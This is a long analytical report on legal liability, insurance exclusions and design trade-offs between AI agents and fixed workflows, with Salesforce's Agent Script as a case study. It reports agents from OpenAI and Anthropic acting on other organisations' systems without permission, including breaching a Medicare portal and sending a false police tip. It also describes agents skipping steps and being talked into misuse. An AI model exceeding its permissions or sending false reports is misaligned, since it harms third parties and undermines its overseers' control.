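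Another rule may help the makers of agents. Member states may excuse a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have kept this defense or plan to, while Finland's draft leaves it out. An agent's maker could invoke it more plausibly than someone who wrote a faulty refund rule, which a simple test would have exposed. But people in the industry know that language models make mistakes, so the maker would need to show that nobody could have discovered the particular defect, not just that the maker hadn't predicted the error.

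In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and links the renewed debate to recent incidents with agents. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over reviving such rules. Until they agree, people who lose money through an agent's mistake have to rely on contract law and each country's ordinary rules on fault.

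### Rules that reward auditable design

Some rules regulate a system's design before any harm occurs. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. In the first two cases, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

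Article 22 applies to simple scripts as well as agents. A lender that uses five lines of code to reject applicants has made a solely automated decision, so it cannot avoid the rule by fixing the steps in advance. The rule favors human review, but a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen is unlikely to satisfy it.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI from software that only executes rules people wrote, rather than agents from workflows. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, providers of AI systems must build ones that record events automatically and that people can effectively oversee. Companies using these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties don't apply to a hiring script written purely in code, but they do apply if a model ranks applicants in one of the steps, even when the order of steps is fixed.

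The 2024 Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, with a latest start date of December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) describes enforcement and new transparency rules starting on August 2, 2026. A company should check which date governs its own system before relying on the delay. A vendor designing a hiring product that will be in use for years has reason to include logging now, whichever date applies.

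The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency took a related approach in their 2011 guidance on model risk. They expected banks to document their models, have them tested by people who hadn't built them, and monitor the results. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, so a script that compares a purchase date with a deadline would usually fall outside it. A bank can test a fixed credit formula once and repeat the test when the formula changes. An agent's autonomy makes testing more expensive even if it makes no errors, because the bank has to test the model, the tools and the permissions together, and do much of this again after each upgrade.

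### When developers' own agents cause harm

In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic acted on other organizations' systems without permission. In each case, the company that developed the model had also deployed it, so there was no separate vendor or customer to share the blame.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".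 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The direct harm was small in both cases, and the reported consequences were political and regulatory, not payments to victims. Both companies may still be fined. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers consider such testing exempt as research.

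Liability rules also differ on internal testing. The EU's Product Liability Directive covers products on the market or in service, so it may not cover an agent that is still being tested. California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed or used an AI from arguing in defense that it caused the harm autonomously, and this includes a developer sued over a test.

For an ordinary company, legal exposure depends more on what a system is permitted to do than on whether it is a fixed workflow or an agent. A refund script can't send a tip to the police because nobody wrote that step, and a refund agent can't either if its only tools look up orders and propose payments. A company can therefore limit its exposure by restricting an agent's tools, without fixing the order of its steps.

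### Repeated errors and incriminating logs

A fixed workflow limits surprises, but it can repeat one mistake on a large scale. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran in the second half of the 2010s, used a formula that spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly over two-week periods. The formula involved no language model and worked as its designers intended, but it produced debts that people with irregular earnings didn't owe. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

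Customers can sue more easily when an automated system repeats the same mistake. If a refund script wrongly refuses 5,000 shoppers $60 each, they lose $300,000 in total, and a lawyer can represent them together because one rule caused every refusal. If an agent makes 5,000 different mistakes, each shopper has a separate $60 complaint, which few will pursue. The company may therefore pay for a larger share of the losses caused by the script than of those caused by the agent, which gives it a reason to prefer the agent even though the harm is the same.

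In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin let the claims proceed partly because Mobley plausibly alleged that a common component of Workday's tools had disadvantaged him with many employers. Workday now argues that two different companies built the tools, that each customer configured them separately, and that responsibility depends on the individual job. A vendor of agents could similarly argue that its agents vary, but that argument might fail if they all run on one model with the same bias.

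Records can help or hurt the company that keeps them. Workday says there is no evidence that its tools scored most of the people in the age group. A complete log of scores could show which applicants were scored and which were not. Another article by Maatman and colleagues, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describes a May 2026 order in the same case. The order let Workday withhold its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and run the tests to give legal advice. But Workday had to hand over reports on the makeup of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools and the reports bear on whether it knew of any disparities.

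A company would find it harder to withhold a system's ordinary operating logs than a lawyer's tests, because it keeps the logs to run its business. A script's log is short and shows which rule applied. An agent's log may include every message, search and intermediate explanation, which gives the other side far more to quote. But the log can also show, for example, that the agent checked the delivery date and asked for a photograph before refusing a refund, which may be the company's best evidence that it took care.

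Deleting the logs is risky because courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence, and some rules require it to keep records. But a company can make sure that someone acts on what the logs show. If a log contains forty complaints about the same wrong refund rule and nobody changed it, the shoppers' lawyer can use the log as evidence that the company knew about the error, rather than having to argue that it should have known.

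## How insurers treat AI systems

An insurer's terms can affect which AI system a company chooses. The insurer can charge more for a riskier design, refuse to cover it, limit payouts, or require safeguards such as logs and human approval. The main change in 2026 has been a sharp rise in refusals, called exclusions. The standard exclusions apply to systems that use generative AI, whether or not they choose their own steps.

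The price of insurance could strongly affect whether companies keep human review. The hypothetical company in the earlier example saves $400,000 a year by dropping review and accepts a 10% annual chance of a $5 million loss. An insurer that covers the whole loss and knows about the missing review has to charge at least $500,000 a year extra, which is more than the company saves. If the policy pays at most $2 million, the extra premium could be as low as $200,000. A company with only $1 million in assets would also risk losing those, an expected loss of $100,000 a year, but the total of $300,000 would still be less than it saves by dropping review. If the insurer never asks about review, the premium gives the company no reason to keep it.

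Insurers have changed professional practice through price before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how malpractice insurers gave discounts of 15 to 25% to anesthesiologists who adopted new safety practices. The patient death rate fell tenfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, to 1 in 100,000, though insurers weren't the only cause. The paper argues for more AI insurance, and Trout works for a company that provides it.

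### Silent cover

Many policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover an AI-related loss by default, which lawyers call silent cover. The law firm Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) gives the example of a cyber or property policy that might cover a supply chain disruption caused by an AI failure on a logistics platform. Trout and colleagues estimate that silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

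Silent cover, where a policy covers AI losses without mentioning AI, favors whichever design is riskier. An insurer that hasn't asked about AI can't charge a company more for using an agent than for using a script, so companies with careful systems help pay for the losses of companies with careless ones. Insurers also worry that a single fault could cause many claims at once. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run and causes thousands of identical claims.

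### The standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers base their policies. General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages their property, or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add any of three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI to their policies.

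| Form | What it removes | Invented example of a claim at risk |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A model overlooks a safety complaint and a customer is hurt |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | A chatbot falsely calls a competitor a fraud |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and damage under separate cover for products and completed work | A balcony designed with AI collapses after the builder has left |

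CG 40 48, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as any system that learns from data and has "the ability to create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. The definition doesn't mention autonomy, tools or human review.

The forms matter less for office work than their breadth suggests. General liability insurance wouldn't normally have paid a shopper wrongly refused $60 anyway, because the loss is financial rather than an injury or property damage. It also doesn't normally cover money a company loses by paying the wrong supplier. Companies look to other policies for such losses, including cyber insurance and errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services.

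### How far "arising out of" reaches

The ISO forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, which covers much more than harm caused mainly by it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. The exclusion could apply if that estimate contributes to a later claim. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that incidental use may be enough to trigger the exclusion, even if someone else supplied the AI tool.

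Courts may not read AI exclusions so broadly. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, which takes the policyholder's side, points out that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and have found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. If a lawsuit includes one claim that the policy might cover, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit. Courts may also reject a reading that would leave a business with almost no cover because it uses AI everywhere. These arguments come from older disputes over other exclusions, and as of July 2026 no leading case had settled how they apply to AI.

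### Which designs lose cover

Suppose a customer emails a shop to say a new kettle gave them an electric shock. The shop's system treats the email as an ordinary return and pays the refund. The shop keeps selling the kettle, and it badly injures someone else.

If a language model misread the customer's email, an insurer using the CG 40 47 exclusion can argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, whether the model only chose a label in a fixed workflow or handled the whole case as an agent. The shop could answer that the kettle was dangerous no matter who or what read the email, but it might have to go to court to get paid. If the customer instead picked "damaged" from a menu and a rule script paid the refund, the exclusion doesn't apply because no generative AI was involved.

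So the exclusion gives companies some reason to avoid language models, but it gives companies that already use them little reason to choose a fixed workflow over an agent. If a company has already put its coverage at risk by using a model for a labeling step, switching to an agent puts no more of that coverage at risk, though the company does have to bear any additional losses the agent causes.

The exclusion may also apply to some rule scripts. Because the definition includes code, an insurer could argue that harm from a faulty script arose out of generative AI if a coding agent wrote the script. No court has settled that question, but companies increasingly use coding agents to build fixed automation. Scripts that people wrote themselves are the most clearly outside the exclusion, but they also take the most labor to build and repair.

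The exclusion also makes no exception for human review, since a loss can arise out of AI even if a clerk approved the output. But a company that loses coverage bears more of its own losses, so review is more likely to pay for itself. An exclusion can therefore push a company toward review or a more accurate agent without pushing it toward a fixed workflow.

### Berkley's wider exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for three other kinds of insurance: errors and omissions, directors' and officers' liability, and fiduciary liability, which covers people who manage benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the text. The exclusion applies to claims that stem from anyone's "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, including claims over inadequate AI policies or training, failure to detect AI content made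 by others, and promises made by a chatbot.

Berkley defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers much more than generative AI. A résumé score is probably a prediction or recommendation, so Berkley's exclusion would apply to a model that only scores résumés, while a company could argue that the same model falls outside ISO's definition because it doesn't create content.

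A refund script that compares two dates follows a rule and arguably infers nothing. A scripted chatbot is harder to classify because Berkley lists chatbot promises as an example of AI use. The insurer could argue that any chatbot counts, and the insured company could reply that a script isn't AI under the policy's own definition. That disagreement could decide whether a policy covers a case like Air Canada's, in which nobody established what kind of chatbot gave the wrong answer.

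Berkley's definition closely resembles the one in the EU's AI Act but omits its reference to "varying levels of autonomy." The Big “I”, an association of insurance agents, reports in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* that some other insurers' definitions list autonomous agents alongside large language models and image generators. Since all three count as generative AI, naming agents doesn't disadvantage them relative to a workflow with a model step.

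### How widely insurers use the exclusions

Insurers have prepared to use the exclusions on a large scale. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Rosanes also reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April.

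That headline overstates its evidence, which is a count of filings, not policies. A filing lets an insurer use a form in one state, but the insurer might attach it to every policy or to none. Big “I” calls such forms a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters, who decide what to insure and at what price, apply case by case. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, Carrier Management reported. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described most insurers as still silent on AI.

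Regulators have rarely rejected the AI exclusions. The filings analyst Insuraviews reported that states had approved over 41% of them and rejected less than 1%. The rest were presumably pending or did not need approval. Regulators' reasons for rejection included overly broad wording and missing definitions.

Competition may do more to limit the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a partner at Lathrop GPM, told Carrier Management that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive, and that some insurers might prefer to cover AI for an additional premium. Customers may object too. Gallagher, an insurance broker, warns in *What construction companies should know* that a contractor whose policy includes the exclusion may breach a client's insurance requirements. Even a contractor that never uses AI could be in breach, because the client's contract may specify what the policy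 has to cover.

### Policies that cover AI

A few insurers sell the AI coverage that others are removing. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names the reinsurer Munich Re and the startups Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker. Their policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million, and premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. The published ranges don't match premiums to limits, so we can't tell from them what an insurer charges for a given risk.

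A $50 million limit would be ample for the company facing a possible $5 million loss, but it would cover less than 5% of Workday's hypothetical $1.1 billion bill. Trout and colleagues think total cover could reach the billions by 2030, but only if insurers share data and agree on standards.

One obstacle for insurers is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at those suppliers. This exclusion would affect workflows with a single model step as well as agents. Scripts that different companies wrote separately are less likely to fail together, which gives insurers a reason to prefer them regardless of how often each one fails.

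### What underwriters ask

Some underwriters have begun asking about AI safeguards, according to the insurance adviser Panos Leledakis in Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. They look for human involvement in AI-assisted messages to clients, limits on putting sensitive data into public models, logging and auditing of AI output, access controls, and staff training. But Leledakis calls the practice "directional rather than formalized" and can't confirm that it determines who gets cover.

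Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask how autonomous a system is, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how people oversee it. They recommend testing systems directly, including with deliberate attacks, and repeating the tests as the systems change. They also propose basing premiums on a system's design and safeguards, but no insurer appears to have published a premium that varies with autonomy. The broker Lockton warned in November that autonomous transactions "could prompt different underwriting and pricing" (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*), which suggests that these changes were still to come.

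Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, work out how an insurer might set such a price from an agent's logs. Software scores each action by how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and how uncertain its effects are, among other things. It combines those scores with the value of the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the likely claim. The premium is then

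(1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × average claim in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ is the insurer's markup, and λ sets the extra charge for rare, large losses. Autonomy raises the premium only if it raises one of those two amounts. The insurer calls for review before a risky action only if it expects the review to save more in claims than it costs. A company would apply the same test to its own invoices.

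In a simulated portfolio, this method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per case compared with charging every user of a product the same. Under the uniform price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per case, while some financial companies underpaid by up to $55,000. But Xu and colleagues wrote the rules that generated the simulated losses, so the result shows that the method can recover those rules, not that it can predict real claims. On 5,000 real runs by coding agents, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

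Xu and colleagues also conclude that nobody can price an unrestricted general-purpose agent from its logs, because its past work is too poor a guide to what it will do next. An insurer needs a defined role, limited permissions and many comparable runs. A fixed workflow meets these requirements automatically. The refund agent with four tools could also meet them, but the one with only a goal and broad access probably couldn't. Insurers who price this way would favor narrow permissions and a good audit trail, while letting an agent choose its own steps within those permissions.

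### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers had a similar problem with hacking. About twenty years ago, Lyons writes, they realized that ordinary policies were covering data breaches they had never priced. They added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies, whose premiums grew to about $16 billion a year worldwide. Insuraviews' analysts expect AI exclusions to develop similarly, with some insurers excluding all AI and others restoring cover for AI use that a company discloses and can audit.

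When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability, buyers could turn to separate cyber policies, which already existed. By contrast, Rosanes reported in August 2026 that no "admitted" product, meaning one that state regulators oversee in the ordinary way, replaced the lost AI cover. In November, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quoted Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risks.

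Even with a separate market for AI insurance, companies may be unable to insure most of their losses. Trout and colleagues report that businesses with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach. If AI policies cover a similar share, companies will still bear most of the cost of an agent's errors.

Many cyber insurers eventually made their customers use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout and colleagues argue that competition for customers had weakened insurers' ability to demand such controls earlier, and that wider use of them might have lessened the ransomware attacks that caused premiums to swing abruptly in 2020 and 2021.

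Trout and colleagues suggest a comparable minimum standard for agents, under which each agent has access only to the tools and data its job requires. A shop could meet that standard by removing its refund agent's access to supplier accounts, without writing any fixed steps. Existing cyber controls may not be enough, since Hinton reports that they didn't help in 92% of AI incidents.

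## Systems that combine fixed steps with agents

A company can give an insurer narrow permissions and a good audit trail by using a hybrid system with only the risky steps in code. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records and sales, moved its main AI product, Agentforce, in this direction. Companies use Agentforce to build agents that answer customers, screen job candidates or update sales records. In its first version, a language model chose every action. In October 2025 Salesforce announced a way to fix some of those choices in code.

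### What went wrong with the first design

The first version of Agentforce ran as a loop in which the model read the customer's latest message, assigned it to a topic, chose an action and wrote a reply. Gulal Kumar and Miriam McCabe of Salesforce explain in a technical guide that even a simple exchange needed at least three model calls, and a task with several steps needed five or more. The system also kept no record of which steps a customer had completed, so it could lose an account number or send the customer back to a finished step.

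Small changes in the message, the instructions or the model could send the same request through different steps. A loan workflow might pass a company's tests and then follow different steps in production. Kumar and McCabe add that "the agent decided" is not a defensible answer in a compliance review.

Vernon Keenan, an analyst who defends the later design change in *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, reports that models began omitting steps when customers gave them more than eight instructions. One customer, the home-security company Vivint, found that its agent wasn't sending satisfaction surveys despite clear instructions.

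Salesforce also had trouble with drift, in which an agent's behavior moves away from its purpose. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes an agent that wrote and graded quizzes to teach the company's sellers about new products. One day it tested them on the main selling points, and another day it focused on a minor technical detail from a 50-page paper. Agents also lost focus when users asked distracting questions, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*.

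These accounts concern models from 2025 or earlier, and none gives a failure rate. The nearest figure is in Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, which reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, put the agents' accuracy at about 93% in 2025. At that rate, agents would get about 7,000 of 100,000 refund requests wrong, though it isn't clear how many of the errors were skipped steps.

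### How Agent Script divides the work

In Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents*, Salesforce vice president Nancy Xu says companies can't use an agent at scale if it doesn't verify a customer's identity first. Salesforce's remedy was Agent Script, a language for specifying how an agent behaves. The new version of Agentforce went on general sale in February 2026.

An Agent Script file can hold two kinds of instruction. Logic instructions are conditions and actions that run as code, such as fetching the order history whenever there is a customer ID. Prompt instructions are written in ordinary language for the model to interpret. Software turns the file into a graph of steps, and a program called the Atlas Reasoning Engine works through them, calling the model at steps with a prompt instruction and running code at the rest.

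The file divides the agent into subagents, each responsible for one kind of request. A model usually chooses which subagent should take a message, although the engine can skip that model call if the choice is obvious. Within a subagent, code runs before the model and can check who the customer is and load the relevant records. The model then interprets the message and chooses among the tools the code has made available. Each time a tool returns a result, the cycle repeats, including the opening checks. After the model replies, more code can examine the results and pick the next subagent.

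Kumar and McCabe use a bank transfer as an example.

| Stage of the transfer | What code does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting details | Checks for two accounts and an amount above zero | Asks for whatever is missing |
| Applying the limit | Compares the amount with a set limit | Explains the customer's options if the amount is too high |
| Checking the balance | Fetches the balance and calculates any shortfall | Passes on the result |
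| Sending the money | Makes the transfer tool available and fills in the details | Calls the tool |

The transfer tool doesn't appear in the model's list of tools until every check has succeeded, so no customer can talk the model into using it early. This works only if code, not the model, records that the checks have succeeded. The account numbers and the amount come from stored values, so the model can't change them when it calls the tool. But if the model misunderstood the amount the customer gave, the checks might not catch the error, since a wrong amount can still be positive and below the limit.

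A script can also contain mistakes. If a tool stays available after the model has used it and there is no instruction to stop, the model may call it repeatedly, which could send a customer's transfer twice. The platform also skips code meant to run after the model's reply when it shows a tool's output directly to the customer, so Kumar and McCabe advise moving essential checks to the start of the next subagent.

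They say little about logs, except that the results of coded steps go through "full audit logging". The transfer agent also stores a short explanation whenever a check fails. If the log includes that explanation, an auditor can see that the balance was too low without interpreting anything the model wrote.

### Why Salesforce changed course

In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, said the company had trusted the models more a year earlier. According to The Decoder, she blamed their randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Some commentators concluded that Salesforce was retreating from AI.

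Salesforce disputed this. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan that models remained essential for conversation and flexible reasoning but became less consistent as processes grew more complex. He gave the example of the staffing company Adecco, whose AI agents talk naturally with job candidates but have to follow the screening process exactly. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) called adding fixed steps "a step forward".

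Both sides agree that models didn't follow long processes reliably and that code took over part of the job. They disagree mostly about whether to call this a retreat. Salesforce had announced Agent Script two months before the report appeared, so the bad publicity didn't cause the change.

Salesforce profits from the conclusion it reached. It says its older applications supply the business rules, workflows and permissions that agents need. If a model could run a sales department with only a database and an email account, customers would have less reason to pay for those applications. Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work*, a sales page, warns that most models "skip steps, ignore rules, and hallucinate facts" and offers scripting as the solution.

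Even so, the faults were probably real. Salesforce had promoted the first version heavily, so it gained nothing by admitting that agents skipped steps, unless it could sell the fix. Vivint's missing surveys also point to a real problem. But Salesforce's broader claim that language models can't do critical work alone deserves more doubt, because the company has a commercial interest in it and its evidence comes from older models.

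### Agentforce in autumn 2026

By September 2026 Salesforce was selling both more strictly controlled agents and more autonomous ones. *Salesforce expands Agentforce with portfolio of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) lists seven ready-made agents. The supply-chain agent, Marshall, runs back-office processes deterministically and keeps an audit record of every action. The outbound sales agent, Hunter, can pursue a goal for weeks. If a seller asks it to rescue deals at risk of falling through before the quarter ends, Hunter sets a measurable target, plans the work, chooses its tools and revises the plan as circumstances change.

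Some of Hunter's actions need the seller's approval. Rijo (2026) points out in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* that the announcement didn't explain how a company sets the thresholds for approval. Hunter was still in a pilot in September, and Salesforce planned a general release for November. The other six agents were already on sale.

Salesforce was also buying autonomous agents. In June, it announced that it would pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, whose agent resolves customer-service queries from start to finish (Salesforce, 2026). Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that the deal has closed and that Salesforce has agreed to buy Cresta, another customer-service automation company, for $2.7 billion.

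Use of Agentforce has grown, but the published figures don't separate scripted agents from autonomous ones. Tech Brew reported 12,000 customers in October 2025, about 8% of Salesforce's total. By December, more than 18,500 organizations were adopting or deploying it. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that Salesforce's AI features and agents together handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter to October 2026, compared with a restated 4 billion earlier.

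Revenue from Salesforce's Agentforce has become harder to track. Its annual recurring revenue passed $1.5 billion in the quarter to July, according to *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026). That is about 3% of the $46 billion in revenue that Salesforce expects for the year. The company left the figure out of its December results. It increasingly bundles agents with its other software, and Salesforce (2026) now reports Agentforce together with the applications that contain it. In September it removed the Agentforce name from some of its top products, according to *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* (Dina, 2026).

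In August, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reported that customers were still working out how to benefit from the agents. Neither the sales nor the task counts show whether buyers prefer scripts or autonomy.

### Agents that must pass a fixed check

Agent Script puts code between a model's decisions. A company can instead let the agent work freely in a limited environment and check the result before it takes effect. GitHub, which hosts software projects, took this approach with its Copilot coding agent, introduced in May 2025. The agent works in a temporary environment with restricted internet access, where it can read files, change code and run tests in any order. It can save changes only to its own separate version of the code. Someone other than the developer who assigned the task has to approve the changes before they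 join the main version.

A cheap, accurate check can make an unreliable agent useful. Suppose an agent writes correct code in 60% of attempts, and automatic tests accept all correct code and reject 95% of faulty code. If the agent retries after each rejection and the attempts are independent, about 3% of the accepted code is faulty, and the average job takes 1.6 attempts. If the tests reject only half of the faulty code, 25% of the accepted code is faulty. A company using such an agent may therefore gain more from better tests than from a better model.

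Checking the finished work isn't enough if the agent can affect other things along the way. Testing the code won't undo an email that the agent has already sent, so the limits on its environment also matter.

Business software can check each action instead. In August, Salesforce (2026) announced a partnership called Claudeforce, which lets salespeople work in Anthropic's Claude while it reads and updates their sales records through Salesforce's software. Salesforce introduced a similar connection for ChatGPT in December. Wheatley reports that Desiree Motamedi, Salesforce's chief product marketing officer, said companies' existing permissions, workflows and controls carry over. The model chooses the steps, but Salesforce's rules limit what it can change.

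This arrangement could keep Salesforce's rules valuable even if customers stop scripting their agents. Benioff said in August that agents' use of Salesforce's applications through two kinds of direct connection had grown sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). He didn't give the starting level, which may have been low.

### Agents that write fixed workflows

An AI system can also produce a workflow that later runs as code, as on Malik's platform and in *Compiled AI*. Salesforce sells a coding agent called Agentforce Vibes to developers on its platform. Agent Script can run ordinary code as a fixed step, so a developer could have a coding agent write that step and then run it thousands of times without a model.

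This reduces the cost of human review as well as model fees. In the invented invoice example, full review of the agent's decisions costs $400,000 a year. If a coding agent instead revises a script ten times a year, and an expert spends two hours at $100 an hour checking each new version, review costs $2,000 a year, or 2 cents per invoice. But a mistake the expert misses could affect thousands of invoices, so the company should also test each version on old invoices whose correct results it knows.

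Cheaper scripts also make more tasks worth scripting. Imagine a company with 1,000 kinds of task, where the kth most common comes up 100,000/k times a year. The most common then comes up 100,000 times and the second most common 50,000 times. An agent could handle every kind, but each case would cost more than with a finished script, counting fees, errors and review. A script pays for itself if that extra cost, multiplied by the number of cases a year, is at least the yearly cost of building and maintaining the script.

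| Invented example: yearly cost of one script | Extra cost of using the agent, per case | Kinds of task worth scripting | Share of all cases that scripts handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1.00 | 20 | 48% |
| $500 | $1.00 | 200 | 79% |
| $500 | $0.10 | 20 | 48% |

If coding agents cut the cost of scripting a fixed workflow from $5,000 to $500, the company runs ten times as many scripts, and the share of cases left for the agent falls from 52% to 21%. Using agents to build software here reduces the share of the company's work that agents handle. But if the agent's extra cost also falls by nine tenths, as in the last row, the company goes back to 20 scripts.

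Better models lower the costs of both agents and scripts, so the number of fixed workflows depends on which cost falls faster. Human review limits how far the cost of agents can fall, and repairs limit how far the cost of scripts can fall when tasks change often. The size of the effect depends on how common the rarer tasks are. The even decline in this example is an assumption.

### Which constraints will last

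Salesforce has given two impressions of how long its scripts will be necessary. In the article about its quiz agent, Salesforce compares today's agents to interns, who follow a script until they prove reliable, and expects the scripts to loosen over time. Kumar and McCabe, however, advise developers to write a decision as code whenever they can, because every unnecessary model call adds cost, delay and variability. Which view is right depends on why a company imposed the constraint.

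Some constraints compensate for a weak model. A developer may repeat "always verify the customer's identity" in a prompt, give fewer than eight instructions, or split a simple job among several subagents so that the model doesn't lose track of which step it is on. A model that reliably follows forty instructions makes these measures unnecessary.

Salesforce has already loosened one such constraint. Its own customer-service agent recommended competitors' software, so the company forbade it to mention any other company's product. The agent then couldn't help customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce replaced the ban with a general instruction to act in the customer's best interest while keeping its identity as a Salesforce employee. Salesforce says this worked better than either the ban or having no rule, but the instruction relies on the model's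 judgment more than the ban did.

Under separation of duties, whoever changes a supplier's bank details can't also approve a payment to that supplier. Companies apply this rule even to honest and experienced accountants, because a criminal may deceive one or steal a password. A better model may be harder to deceive, but if one agent does both jobs, a single successful deception is enough to misdirect a payment. Assigning the jobs to two agents helps less if they use the same model, because the same deception may work on both.

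Spending limits reduce the damage from rare errors. By the formula for when review pays, spending $4 of a clerk's time to review a payment that could lose $1 million is worthwhile if the agent gets more than about one in 225,000 such payments wrong, assuming the clerk catches 90% of errors. A company can raise the limit as its agent improves, but it saves little by removing the limit, because few payments are that large. The limit also has to apply to the right amount. The one in the bank-transfer example doesn't restrict the total, because a customer who exceeds it may split the sum into several transfers.

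Legally required approval doesn't depend on the model's ability. Where the law gives people a right to human intervention in an automated decision, a company has to provide it until the law changes, even if its reviewers never find a mistake.

A fixed step can serve more than one purpose. Code that checks a caller's identity ensures that the model doesn't skip the check by mistake, and it also prevents a fraudster from talking the model out of it. Better models mostly solve the first problem but only partly solve the second, so the company would probably keep the code. Simple calculations are likely to stay in code too, since comparing two dates this way takes very little computation and gives the same answer every time.

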